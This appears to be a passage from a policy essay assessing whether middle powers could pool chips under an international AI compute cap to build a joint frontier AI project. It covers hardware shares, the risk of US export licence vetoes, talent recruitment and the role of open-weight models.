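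Pooling would work fairly well under a cap, because members could combine chips they were already entitled to. If governments divided 10 million H100-equivalents a year by economic size, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would together receive about 2.4 million. A tenth of one year's share would give a joint project 240,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computation than that. If governments instead divided chips by current computing power, a tenth of the EU's share alone would be 50,000, and the same run would take about two months.

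So hardware need not be the main obstacle, as long as the agreement does not also ban large training runs. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations would leave the project little to do except improve and run existing models. Designers of a cap might also object to any new frontier developer, since each one adds to the competition they want to slow. The blueprint responds that a public project could concentrate on trustworthy AI and would not need to chase market share. This response is more convincing if the project accepts the same inspections as everyone else.

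Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that the plan needs American-designed chips, so Washington could stop it by refusing licences. The draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that some officials might want to. The producing countries could answer that American companies need their factories, memory and machines just as badly. A reserved share of chips with no conditions on their use would address the problem more directly.

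Talent may be the weakest part of the plan. The blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that total includes people born in France or Canada who now work for American companies. Persuading them to leave would take very high salaries, and probably early evidence that the project could succeed.

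Middle powers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they might reasonably ask why they should spend billions on a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues argued in November 2025 that security agencies will press for an end to open releases as models become more dangerous, and that permanently following the leaders would make whole economies less productive. A year later, the best open-weight model was only three months behind in general ability, so the wider gap they feared has not yet appeared. But restrictions that could cause it have begun, and a government that waits for open releases to stop will have no joint project ready when they do.

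The project could be useful even if it never reached the frontier. The United States negotiated with Europe over Galileo before Europe had launched any satellites for it, and a credible plan for a joint model might also improve the terms of American access. The four producing countries could ask for the right to take part in such a project as a condition of accepting the cap, since that right would be much harder to obtain afterwards.
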